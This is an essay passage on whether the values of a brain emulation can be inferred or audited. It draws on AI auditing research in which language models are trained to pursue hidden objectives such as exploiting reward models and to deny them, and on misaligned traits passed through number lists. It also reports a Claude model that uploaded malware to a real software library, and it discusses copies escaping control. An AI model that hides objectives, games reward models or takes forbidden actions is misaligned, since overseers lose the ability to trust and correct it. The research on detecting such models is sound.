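Scientists usually get rid of contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A program that produces p and R can also produce π with one short extra instruction, which is to apply p to R. If that instruction has length $c_1$, then for every pair that fits,

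$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1.$$

Conversely, a program that produces π needs only a few more lines to produce any pair in the table. For the perfect player, the lines would be "score 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, then take the action with the highest score". If the extra lines have length $c_2$, then

$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

So the absurd pairs are at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits. A sensible account of Nora is probably a good deal longer, because it must also record which of her moves were mistakes, and π doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it. They also have to assume an ordinary programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest program.

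Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help. The absurd pairs still do well if the measure also penalises long running times. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but a combination of two of them, with one used on weekdays and the other at weekends, could still satisfy it.

### What copying avoids and what it leaves unknown

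An emulation team never has to choose among these pairs. It reproduces whatever produces π, so an exact copy loses to Elsie whenever Nora would and for the same reason, whether that is kindness or a blind spot in her play. Methods that infer a person's reward function from her behaviour, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, lack this protection. A machine that knows π but assumes nothing about p cannot make itself safe by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits Nora's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible *regret*, which is the shortfall from the best it could have done for her.

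But a team that never separates p from R never learns R. This hardly matters to people who only want another Nora. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to make the copy more intelligent. Suppose engineers replace the copy's planner with a flawless one:

- If R rewards winning, the improved copy beats Elsie easily.
- If R rewards Elsie's pleasure, the improved copy still loses, but more convincingly.
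- If R rewards only doing what π does, the improved copy plays exactly as before.

Engineers who corrected apparent lapses of attention might therefore remove Nora's kindness. Running the copy faster doesn't require them to decide what to correct, at least at first, because the copy still responds to each history as it did before.

### Assumptions about how people go wrong

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. Behaviour and simplicity alone could not produce this agreement, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share further assumptions about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions *normative* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

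A common assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them but make random errors. The probability of an action then grows with its value $V$:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta V(a)}.$$

A larger β means fewer errors. The invented example of the faulty copy in the previous section was a case of this formula with β = 2. If $u$ is a person's gain minus the weight she puts on someone else's loss, she takes the gain with probability

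$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2u}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2)(-u)}}.$$

The right-hand side describes a person who dislikes her own gains, enjoys other people's losses, and tends to choose whatever she likes less. She would behave exactly like the original at every offer, so the tester could measure how much the original cared about others only by assuming that β was positive.

People's errors are often systematic rather than random. Suppose Nora always allows twenty minutes for a weekly walk that takes thirty, so she arrives ten minutes late every time. A model that treats errors as random will infer that she likes being late. Researchers have built models that allow for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasures, but someone has to identify and measure each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers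 influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person's errors would need a number for each such effect.

Choosing the assumptions can also mean taking sides about values, because they determine whether, for example, the ethicist who eats beef has made a mistake or got what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a description of Nora's values might partly reflect where its author grew up. Nora could supply the assumptions herself, say by telling the team to disregard what she does when exhausted. But she would then be stating some of her values, and she might state them wrongly.

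### Two programs that make the same bet

Another reply is that investigators can look inside the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and think she will lose. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites in this hand.

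They then write two short programs, either of which could be Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants the money.

This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program stand for. The variable for Alice's chance of winning has a helpful name, but the name could be misleading, and neurons have no names. A complete listing of Nora's emulation would make her tendencies explicit in the sense Collins meant when he said science could in principle spell out somatic knowledge, but no one could tell from the listing which numbers made her keep promises.

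### Neurons that track the value of juice

Neuroscientists have nevertheless identified what some neurons represent. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. The recordings came from the orbitofrontal cortex, the region where the patient EVR had his injury. The activity of some neurons varied with the value of one of the juices on offer. Other neurons tracked the value of the chosen juice, and a third group tracked which juice the monkey chose.

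The researchers inferred these values from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey was as willing to take one drop of juice A as three drops of juice B, then A was worth three times as much as B to that monkey. This assumes that monkeys generally take the juice they want, which is reasonable for a thirsty monkey, but it means that the recordings do not measure wanting independently of behaviour.

Dopamine neurons carry a different signal. They fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. In the mathematical theory of learning from rewards, this *reward prediction error* is

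$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, $V(s)$ is the future reward the animal expected a moment ago, $V(s')$ is what it expects now, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Mineault and colleagues suggest that scientists might record δ and work backwards to $r$.

If a burst of dopamine means things have gone better than expected, such recordings could count against the reading on which Nora hates whatever she chooses. But they would not by themselves show what had pleased her. A burst when she opens a letter from Tom's sister could mean that she enjoys the letter itself ($r$) or that it makes her expect a visit (which raises $V(s')$). Even a correct value for $r$ would need careful interpretation, because a person can get a reward from something he does not want to want, as Frankfurt's addict does from his drug.

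Songbirds provide the clearest example of a learned standard in a brain. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises it. According to Mineault and colleagues, the bird's dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its song comes out better than expected and go quieter when it comes out worse, with millisecond precision. The bird learns the standard from another bird, much as Nora may have learned from her parents how seriously to take a promise. An investigator can compare the bird's song with a recording of the tutor's, but no comparable recording exists for promise-keeping.

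### From juice to fairness

Suppose someone has ten pounds to divide and offers Nora two. A program that has learned from recordings of her earlier choices predicts that she will refuse, and she does. The correct prediction doesn't show that she values fairness, because she might have refused out of spite, out of dislike for the person making the offer, or to impress a friend who was watching.

The juice experiment has few such rival explanations, because the options differ in flavour and quantity and the monkey chooses between them hundreds of times. A commitment to fairness has to cover wages, queues, inheritances and arguments between children, which share no sensory feature like flavour. An investigator could distinguish fairness from spite by comparing responses to a mean offer from a person and the same offer from a coin toss, and from showing off by sending the friend away. As with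 behavioural tests, the investigator must already suspect a rival explanation to test for it.

Some commitments may produce no signal to record. If it never occurs to Nora to read her neighbour's post, her brain doesn't have to compute a low value for doing so. Recordings of the neurons that compare options can't reveal the commitment that kept an option from coming up.

The formula $p(R) = \pi$ also treats R as one fixed function, whereas Mineault and colleagues describe the brain's rewards as several functions that keep changing. Food, sleep, affection and social recognition each have their own reward. Many of these rewards shrink as a person gets more of the thing rewarded, and they change with age. Social rewards, which presumably matter most for fairness, are among the least understood, and studies of reward in people have mostly used simple gambling tasks.

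Models with different objectives can also predict the same brain recordings, so a model can match a brain well and still have a different goal. Mineault and colleagues discuss a study of two language models, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English. The models' internal activity predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well, although the listeners spoke only English and their brains were certainly not translating German. Mineault and colleagues think that combining behaviour with recordings from the dopamine system could reduce the ambiguity, but nobody has explored this much.

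### Artificial networks with a planted objective

A working emulation would remove many of the practical obstacles, because investigators could read every simulated neuron and synapse exactly and as often as they liked. Researchers already have this kind of access to artificial neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called *weights*. They can therefore measure how much complete access helps in an *audit*, an outside examination of a system's values.

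Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted an objective in a language model and challenged four teams to find it. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a program that imitates human ratings of answers. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, and trained the language model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes. It also exploited the other five, and new ones described in news articles, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this objective.

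| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's internal activity down into features, many of which become active for one recognisable topic. The researcher who solved the game for Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active. One of them led the researcher to the invented documents, which made up only 0.01 per cent of the general training text that the teams received.

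This result is less encouraging for brain copies than it looks. All three successful teams solved the game by finding those documents in the training data. Team 3 had the weights but never used them. It got the model to mention reward models by writing the start of the model's answers, and planned to search the data for such terms, but a coincidence involving an invented name led it to the documents slightly sooner. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in Team 1's solution. A brain scan would provide the equivalent of the weights without the training data, and no team worked under that condition. Nora's equivalent of training data is her life, and the people studying her copy would have only her diary, her letters and whatever her friends remember.

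Marks and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about techniques from four teams of different sizes and backgrounds. They add that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because a few documents stated the crucial information outright. People rarely acquire a value from a document that describes it.

### Audits of fifty-six models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, addresses some of these limits. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. Another language model, the auditor, questioned each target, used one additional tool and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

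| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings of texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many first words of answers for the target to complete | 51.6% |
| The auditor alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

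The three best tools rely only on what the target model writes. Tools that read or alter its internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had then received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from demonstrations.

People acquire values more as models learn from demonstrations than as models learn from documents. Nora saw her parents keep promises and got into trouble for breaking her own. She probably never read thousands of reports that described her as keeping her word. Text continuation succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits of models that had learned from documents. Its advantage was modest with models that had learned from demonstrations, and mostly disappeared when those models had stronger training against confessing.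 If brains resemble these networks at all, they probably resemble the ones that learned from demonstrations, which were harder to audit.

The figures could improve quickly, because a better auditor might get more from the same tools. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use a tool enough or to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

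### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

The successful teams in the auditing game found documents that stated what the model had learned. But a network can also acquire a preference from data in which no reader can find it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this *subliminal learning* in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the plain lists of numbers and trained a second model on 10,000 of them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

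Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The researchers made a teacher generally ill-behaved by training it to write insecure computer code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. When they showed a model the owl-loving teacher's lists in a prompt, without training it on them, its favourite animals did not change. So the model could not simply read the preference in the numbers.

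The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same starting weights or closely matched ones. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ to them. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some unrelated task. Let $J$ record how the outputs on that task change as each weight changes, so that teacher and student now differ on the task by about $J\Delta$. Training that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J \Delta$, and

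$$\Delta \cdot (J^\top J \Delta) = \lVert J \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So imitating the teacher on any task moves the student towards the teacher overall, or at worst not away from it. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a single small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) found in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the pull towards the teacher stayed weak but positive throughout the training of a small digit-recognition network. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the same outputs need not pull it towards the teacher's trait.

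It is less clear how common the effect is in practice. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that in three openly available models, the effect occurred when researchers used low-rank training (LoRA), which uses less compute and learns a small set of adjustments, but not when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues used that service for their main experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether those results also depended on low-rank training.

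An auditor who tests only for the teacher's trait can also miss what the student has picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes cases in which a teacher's trait strengthened a related trait in the student more than the original one. For example, the student of a teacher that loved emerald might start to favour another colour, and a test for emerald alone would miss the change.

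The calculation offers some hope for copying, because engineers who repaired only a copy's speech might also reduce an attraction to money that they hadn't noticed. Suppose the copy starts with nearly all of Nora's settings and the engineers adjust it by the same kind of training. If Δ is now the small difference between her settings and the copy's, training the copy to speak like her should move its settings towards hers overall. But the inequality adds up all the settings, so the settings for speech could improve enough to make the total positive while the settings for money got worse. Nobody has tried this on an emulation, and a brain's settings may not behave like a network's weights.

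### How a copied brain would differ from an artificial network

An emulation would share the features of artificial networks that help an auditor most. Investigators could save it, rerun it, and alter one neuron at a time to see how its choices changed. If they suspected that certain neurons made Nora's copy resist the publisher's money, they could silence those neurons and make the offer again. Mineault and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have only very limited ways of doing this in a living brain.

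A brain may be easier to read in some respects. Neurons that respond to similar things often sit close together, and evolution has preserved much of the reward system across species. An auditor of Nora's copy would therefore know to start with its dopamine neurons, and could draw on decades of animal experiments. The copy might also help by describing what it was thinking about while investigators watched its neurons, whereas the models in the auditing studies were trained not to confess. It could still misreport its values, as people do, or have its own reasons for hiding them.

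The brain's size would make it much harder to audit than a language model. Mineault and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 trillion synapses, at least a hundred times the number of weights in the largest language models. Its circuits also feed back into themselves, and neuromodulators change how they respond. An auditor would therefore learn less about a brain from a list of all its connections than about a language model from a list of all its weights.

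The auditing studies also gave investigators an easier task than an emulation team would face. Each model was an ordinary network with one peculiar behaviour added, and the auditors had to find that behaviour. There is no neutral version of Nora to which her values were added. Comparing her copy with copies of other people might show that she cares unusually little about money, but it would reveal nothing about the values she shares with all of them.

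The researchers who planted the behaviours knew the answers, so they could mark the auditors' reports. If two teams examined Nora's copy and one reported that it lost to Elsie out of kindness while the other blamed carelessness, nobody would have a known answer to check them against. The teams could silence the neurons each had identified and see whether the copy started winning. But silencing either set might stop it from giving away its queen, and the teams would still have to agree on what those neurons had been doing.

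## What is lost when no one can inspect the values that were transferred

Somebody may have to decide whether to put the copy in charge of something, even if the two teams never agree on why it loses to Elsie. That person can question the copy, test it and look at its neurons, but has no document that sets out what it values. Companies that build language models do write such documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company intends its model to behave. People already use these documents for several purposes, and a team that had only a copy of Nora would need another way to serve each one.

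### What people do with a written statement

People can check a written statement of values before any machine acts on it. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, gives the example of parents who find out how a developer intends its model to treat children, and switch to another model if they are unsatisfied. With a copied brain, people would have to rely on tests and interviews instead. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected psychological testing, staged situations and observation of the software to give a clear picture of a copy's loyalties. This seems too hopeful. Testing would recover some of what is lost, but testers learn mainly about the cases they think of, so the loss is worst where nobody suspects a problem. Someone reading a list of Nora's values might be surprised to find that she thinks promises to the dead lapse after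 fifty years, but a tester would discover this only by happening to ask about a very old promise.

Anyone can also compare two written statements of values. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) contrasts Claude's constitution with a code of conduct that Microsoft published for its own AI in September 2026. Microsoft rejects the idea of AI welfare, whereas Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own, but in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic hopes that Claude will care about humanity as a whole.

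Comparing Nora's copy with her brother's would take longer, but tests would recover much of what was lost. The team could run both copies through thousands of varied choices and look for disagreements. They would not need to know the right answers, and each disagreement would point to a subject worth investigating. The tests would still miss any difference that none of the choices revealed.

Someone who states Nora's values can leave out her temper. Copying her brain copies everything, including the temper, so no one can leave it out unless they can find it in her brain and remove it.

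Finding an error requires some standard of what is correct. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users more. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that this violated OpenAI's own specification, so users could call it a fault rather than a design choice. While Nora is alive, she can serve as the standard for her copy, at least until the two have drifted apart. After she dies, there may be no way to tell whether the copy's harsh decision comes from a bad scan or from her own harshness. If the mistake is in Nora's own values, comparing her with a perfect copy won't reveal it, even while she is alive.

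An error is easier to correct in a document than in a copied brain because an author can amend one clause, although the developer still has to retrain the model. Engineers could alter the copy's neurons, but they must first find the right ones and may change something else as well. They could instead argue with the copy, as people do with one another, or return to an earlier saved state. The loss is partial while Nora can answer questions and much greater once she no longer can.

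Noticing later change is where a copy does best. Changes to a document are easy to see. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record, for example, that a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and removed outdated guidance. But a model can change while its document stays the same. A team with a copy could keep the saved state from the first day and put the same questions to it and to the current version, which nobody can do with a living person. (Comparing the two files directly would help much less. Learning changes synapses too, so most of the differences might be new memories and not new values.)

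Shulman proposes preventing change altogether by replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. This would keep the copy's values fixed, but also its understanding of the world. It also means deleting each copy when it finishes work. The emulations Shulman imagines accept this because they care about the group more than about themselves, but Nora might not accept it.

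A document can also combine the views of many people without requiring them to meet or agree on everything. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. A program then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI used patterns in the disagreements to identify possible changes to the Spec, and adopted some but not others.

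Nobody knows how to merge Nora's brain with her brother's, and no one can produce a single account of what the two jointly want. The loss is partial, because a team could run copies of both brains and let them vote or negotiate, which would give both people's unstated values some influence. But someone would have to decide whose brains to scan and write the voting rule, and different rules could lead to very different decisions.

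Finally, people can object to specific parts of a document that will affect them. OpenAI's participants disagreed with the Model Spec most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience, and the company could accept or refuse each objection. Tom's nephew, who needs an operation that the novel could pay for, might want to contest one line about promises to the dead. If there is only a copy, he can interview it or object to its decisions after it makes them. He can also consent to Nora's judgement as a whole, as people do when they choose a guardian for their children, which is reasonable if he has known her for years. A stranger would know very little about what he was consenting to, so his loss would be almost total.

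### Why people trust judges, doctors and officials

A supporter of copying can reply that people already trust others whose values they have never inspected. Patients let a surgeon operate on them without asking for a full account of the surgeon's ethics, so it may seem unfair to demand one from Nora's copy. Anthropic makes a similar comparison to explain why it gives Claude room for judgement, arguing that people trust experienced professionals to use theirs instead of making them follow rigid checklists.

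Anthropic also says it is reasonable to rely on a good doctor without checking everything she says, provided that she is reliable and people would trust her less if she weren't. Judges, doctors and officials are more likely to meet these conditions because they grew up among the people they serve, colleagues have known them for years, their power is limited, and someone can remove them.

A copy of Nora starts with everything her upbringing gave her, which is an advantage over a machine built from scratch. If it runs at an ordinary speed and talks to ordinary people, it may keep most of this. But if it runs a hundred times as fast as a human brain, it would live through a century between annual reviews. At each review, the world it last shared with its reviewers would be nearly as far in its past as the First World War is in ours.

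Knowledge gained through long acquaintance carries over less well to a copy. What Nora's friends know about her is evidence about her copy only if the scan was accurate. The copy could build up its own record quickly, making ten years' worth of decisions in about five weeks. But the people reviewing those decisions would still read at human speed, so they would have to check a small sample or rely on other copies to check the rest. The record would also cover only the powers the copy had already held, just as a judge who becomes president has a record only as a judge.

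Human officials have limited power partly because they are different people. Suppose that one official in twenty would abuse a certain power. Three officials, chosen independently, share it, and any two of them can act together. The chance that at least two would abuse it is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007.$$

If all three are copies of the same official, either all of them would abuse the power or none would, so the chance of abuse is 0.05, about seven times as high. For the same reason, an appeal from one copy of Nora to another offers very little protection. Shulman imagines the extreme case, in which billions of copies of one saved brain state staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. He writes that such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or become an appalling and permanent tyranny.

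A copy is easier to remove than a judge as long as the team controls the only computer the copy runs on. The team can stop the program, though doing so may wrong the copy. Once copies run on thousands of machines in different countries, stopping them may be impossible, especially if the officials who would have to do it are also copies.

Trust in people also depends partly on documents. Judges usually give written reasons for their decisions, and doctors work under professional codes. In 1798 Thomas Jefferson, quoted in the Harvard Gazette, rejected confidence in officials and wanted to restrain them "from mischief by the chains of the constitution", even though they had grown up in much the same society as he had. With powerful people, limits and the possibility of removal matter more than shared values, and copying a brain provides neither of these safeguards.

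People could supply both from outside by running Nora's copy slowly, allowing only one, giving it a modest job and keeping control of the hardware. They could also require different people's copies to watch one another. Shulman suggests that rival groups of emulations could enforce treaties by sending out joint inspection teams, whose members could each warn the outside world of a violation. The comparison with judges and doctors therefore works well for one copy in an ordinary job with a supervisor, but badly for a vast number of fast copies, the use that would make emulation most powerful.

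### Whether a written statement is an audit

A second reply is that a written statement is no audit either, because the system trained on it may have different dispositions. The companies that write these documents admit this. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution, and that a model could have flawed values without being aware of them. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully match the Model Spec:

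- Training can lag behind revisions of the document.
- It can accidentally teach behaviour that the document rules out.
- It cannot cover every situation that arises in real use.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

Several researchers have measured the gap between developers' published rules and their models' behavior. Ahmed and colleagues took published rules from three developers and wrote 20 test prompts for each rule. A model from the same developer answered the prompts and then judged whether its own answers complied. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts to test OpenAI's models on 225 points in the Model Spec. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested each rule in four ways, from a direct request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. They classed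 a rule as a hard constraint if its wording made it strictly binding.

| Study | Model | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Anthropic's | Anthropic's 2023 constitution | 82% of answers complied |
| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenAI's | Model Spec | 76% of answers complied |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Google's | Rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot | 64% of answers complied |
| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-4o | Model Spec | 72% of answers complied |
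| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Model Spec | 87% of answers complied |
| Rhodes and Singer | GPT-4o | Hard constraints in the Model Spec | Failed 71% of constraints |
| Rhodes and Singer | Two Claude models | Hard constraints in Claude's constitution | Failed 0% and 9% of constraints |

The two results for GPT-4o differ widely, probably in part because Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday requests and avoided trick questions. GPT-4o is also an old model, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since training it. Scores also depend on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer had other models re-mark the same answers, one model's overall score varied by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but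 even when OpenAI tested its own models with its own grader, the best one broke the rules in 11 per cent of its answers.

Departures from the constitution also happen outside tests. The Harvard Gazette reports that a Claude model, Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet. To complete its task, it uploaded malware to a real public software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's hard constraints. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that he would not claim Claude follows the constitution all the time.

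The second reply is right that nobody can learn what Claude will do just by reading its constitution. But researchers needed a document to measure these failures against. Without one, they could have recorded how GPT-4o behaved, but not counted its departures from what OpenAI intended. Flattery shows this better than malware does, because almost anyone would object to malware, while a company might want a flattering model, and OpenAI had written that it did not.

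Nora's case includes one such standard, her promise never to let anyone publish Tom's novel. A stranger who knows about the promise can see that something has gone wrong if her copy sends the manuscript to a printer. But the stranger has nothing to compare the copy's conduct with if it treats Tom's nephew coldly, because Nora never put into words how she ought to treat him.

A standard can be badly worded, and someone still has to interpret it. The Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues tested required models to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set one principle in a specification against another, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. Because these flaws were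 in a written document, outsiders could find them and the developer could fix them, whereas a conflict between two of Nora's loyalties might stay hidden until it affected someone.

Chan identifies a worse problem, which is that a developer probably wouldn't publish an objectionable aim it had given its model, such as a secret loyalty to someone. The model could then follow every published rule and still have that aim. He adds that pressure to report high scores could lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. A published document can help people recognize when a model departs from what the developer chose to write, but it can't assure them about anything else.

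A written statement of values can influence which values a model acquires, as well as describe them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts that discussed a specification before giving them the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier texts had discussed. A brain copy does not need this help, since it already has its original's values.

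Developers also choose how much to write down. Anthropic accepts that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that relying on judgement makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and transparent. It generally prefers judgement anyway, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be very serious. A team with Nora's copy could similarly write down a short list of things the copy must never do and leave the rest to Nora's unwritten judgement.

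### Asking the copy to write its values down

The team could also ask the copy to produce a much longer statement, and then check it. One way to do so would be:

1. Start several runs of the copy from the same saved state, and ask each to describe its values at length, with examples and exceptions.
2. Give the resulting statement to a reader who has never met Nora, and ask the reader to predict what the copy will do in new cases.
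3. Offer those cases to fresh runs that have neither written the statement nor seen it.
4. Wherever the predictions fail, decide whether to amend the statement or treat the choice as a lapse.

Suppose Nora's brain were copied and someone wrote a statement of the copy's values. A reader could use the statement to predict the copy's judgements, and comparing those predictions with its actual judgements would show how much the statement had captured. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it had a program rank answers by applying the Model Spec and compared the results with people's own rankings. If the reader predicted no better than someone who knew only that the copy was a typical adult, the statement would have captured nothing particular to Nora.

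Evidence on human self-report suggests that a copy's first draft of a statement of its values would be useful but incomplete. The copy would probably share its original's blind spots, such as the common inability to explain judgements about intended harm. Outsiders should therefore write part of the statement, based on patterns in the copy's choices, as Cushman and colleagues did with their volunteers.

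The copy's approval of the finished statement would be weak evidence that the statement was accurate, since people readily defend opinions they never reported. The team could check for this by reversing the meaning of a few clauses in a draft and asking a fresh run of the copy to review it. If the copy defended the reversed clauses as its own, its approval of the others should count for little. The test might also show that the copy had no settled view on some subjects, and the statement should then say so.

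The choices in the third step must also require the copy to give something up, because describing good conduct accurately is not enough, and even the patient EVR could do that. The copy should not know that anyone is comparing those choices with a statement. These conditions are hard to meet if the copy expects to be tested. A dishonest copy could write an admirable statement and live up to it until the tests ended, so the scheme detects honest mistakes much better than lies.

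Success in the tests would also provide only limited assurance. Suppose the reader's predictions are right in all of 300 cases that the team picked at random. Because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, the team could be about 95 per cent confident that the predictions fail in fewer than 1 per cent of cases of that kind. A copy that made a million such decisions might still depart from its statement thousands of times. The 1 per cent limit would not apply to cases of a different kind, such as those in which the copy held far more power.

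When what the copy states and what it chooses disagree, the tests cannot settle which should prevail. Suppose the copy writes that promises to the dead are as binding as any others, but lets the student put a chapter of Tom's novel online in a third of its runs. The team could ask the copy which to change, but people who notice such a contradiction may give up either the principle or the judgement. Nora could help by deciding before the scan which should prevail on particular subjects. She would probably choose the statement for Tom's novel, because she wants to be someone who keeps her word even when tempted not to. She might do better to trust the copy's choices when it comforts a frightened child, since she has never been able to explain how she does that herself.
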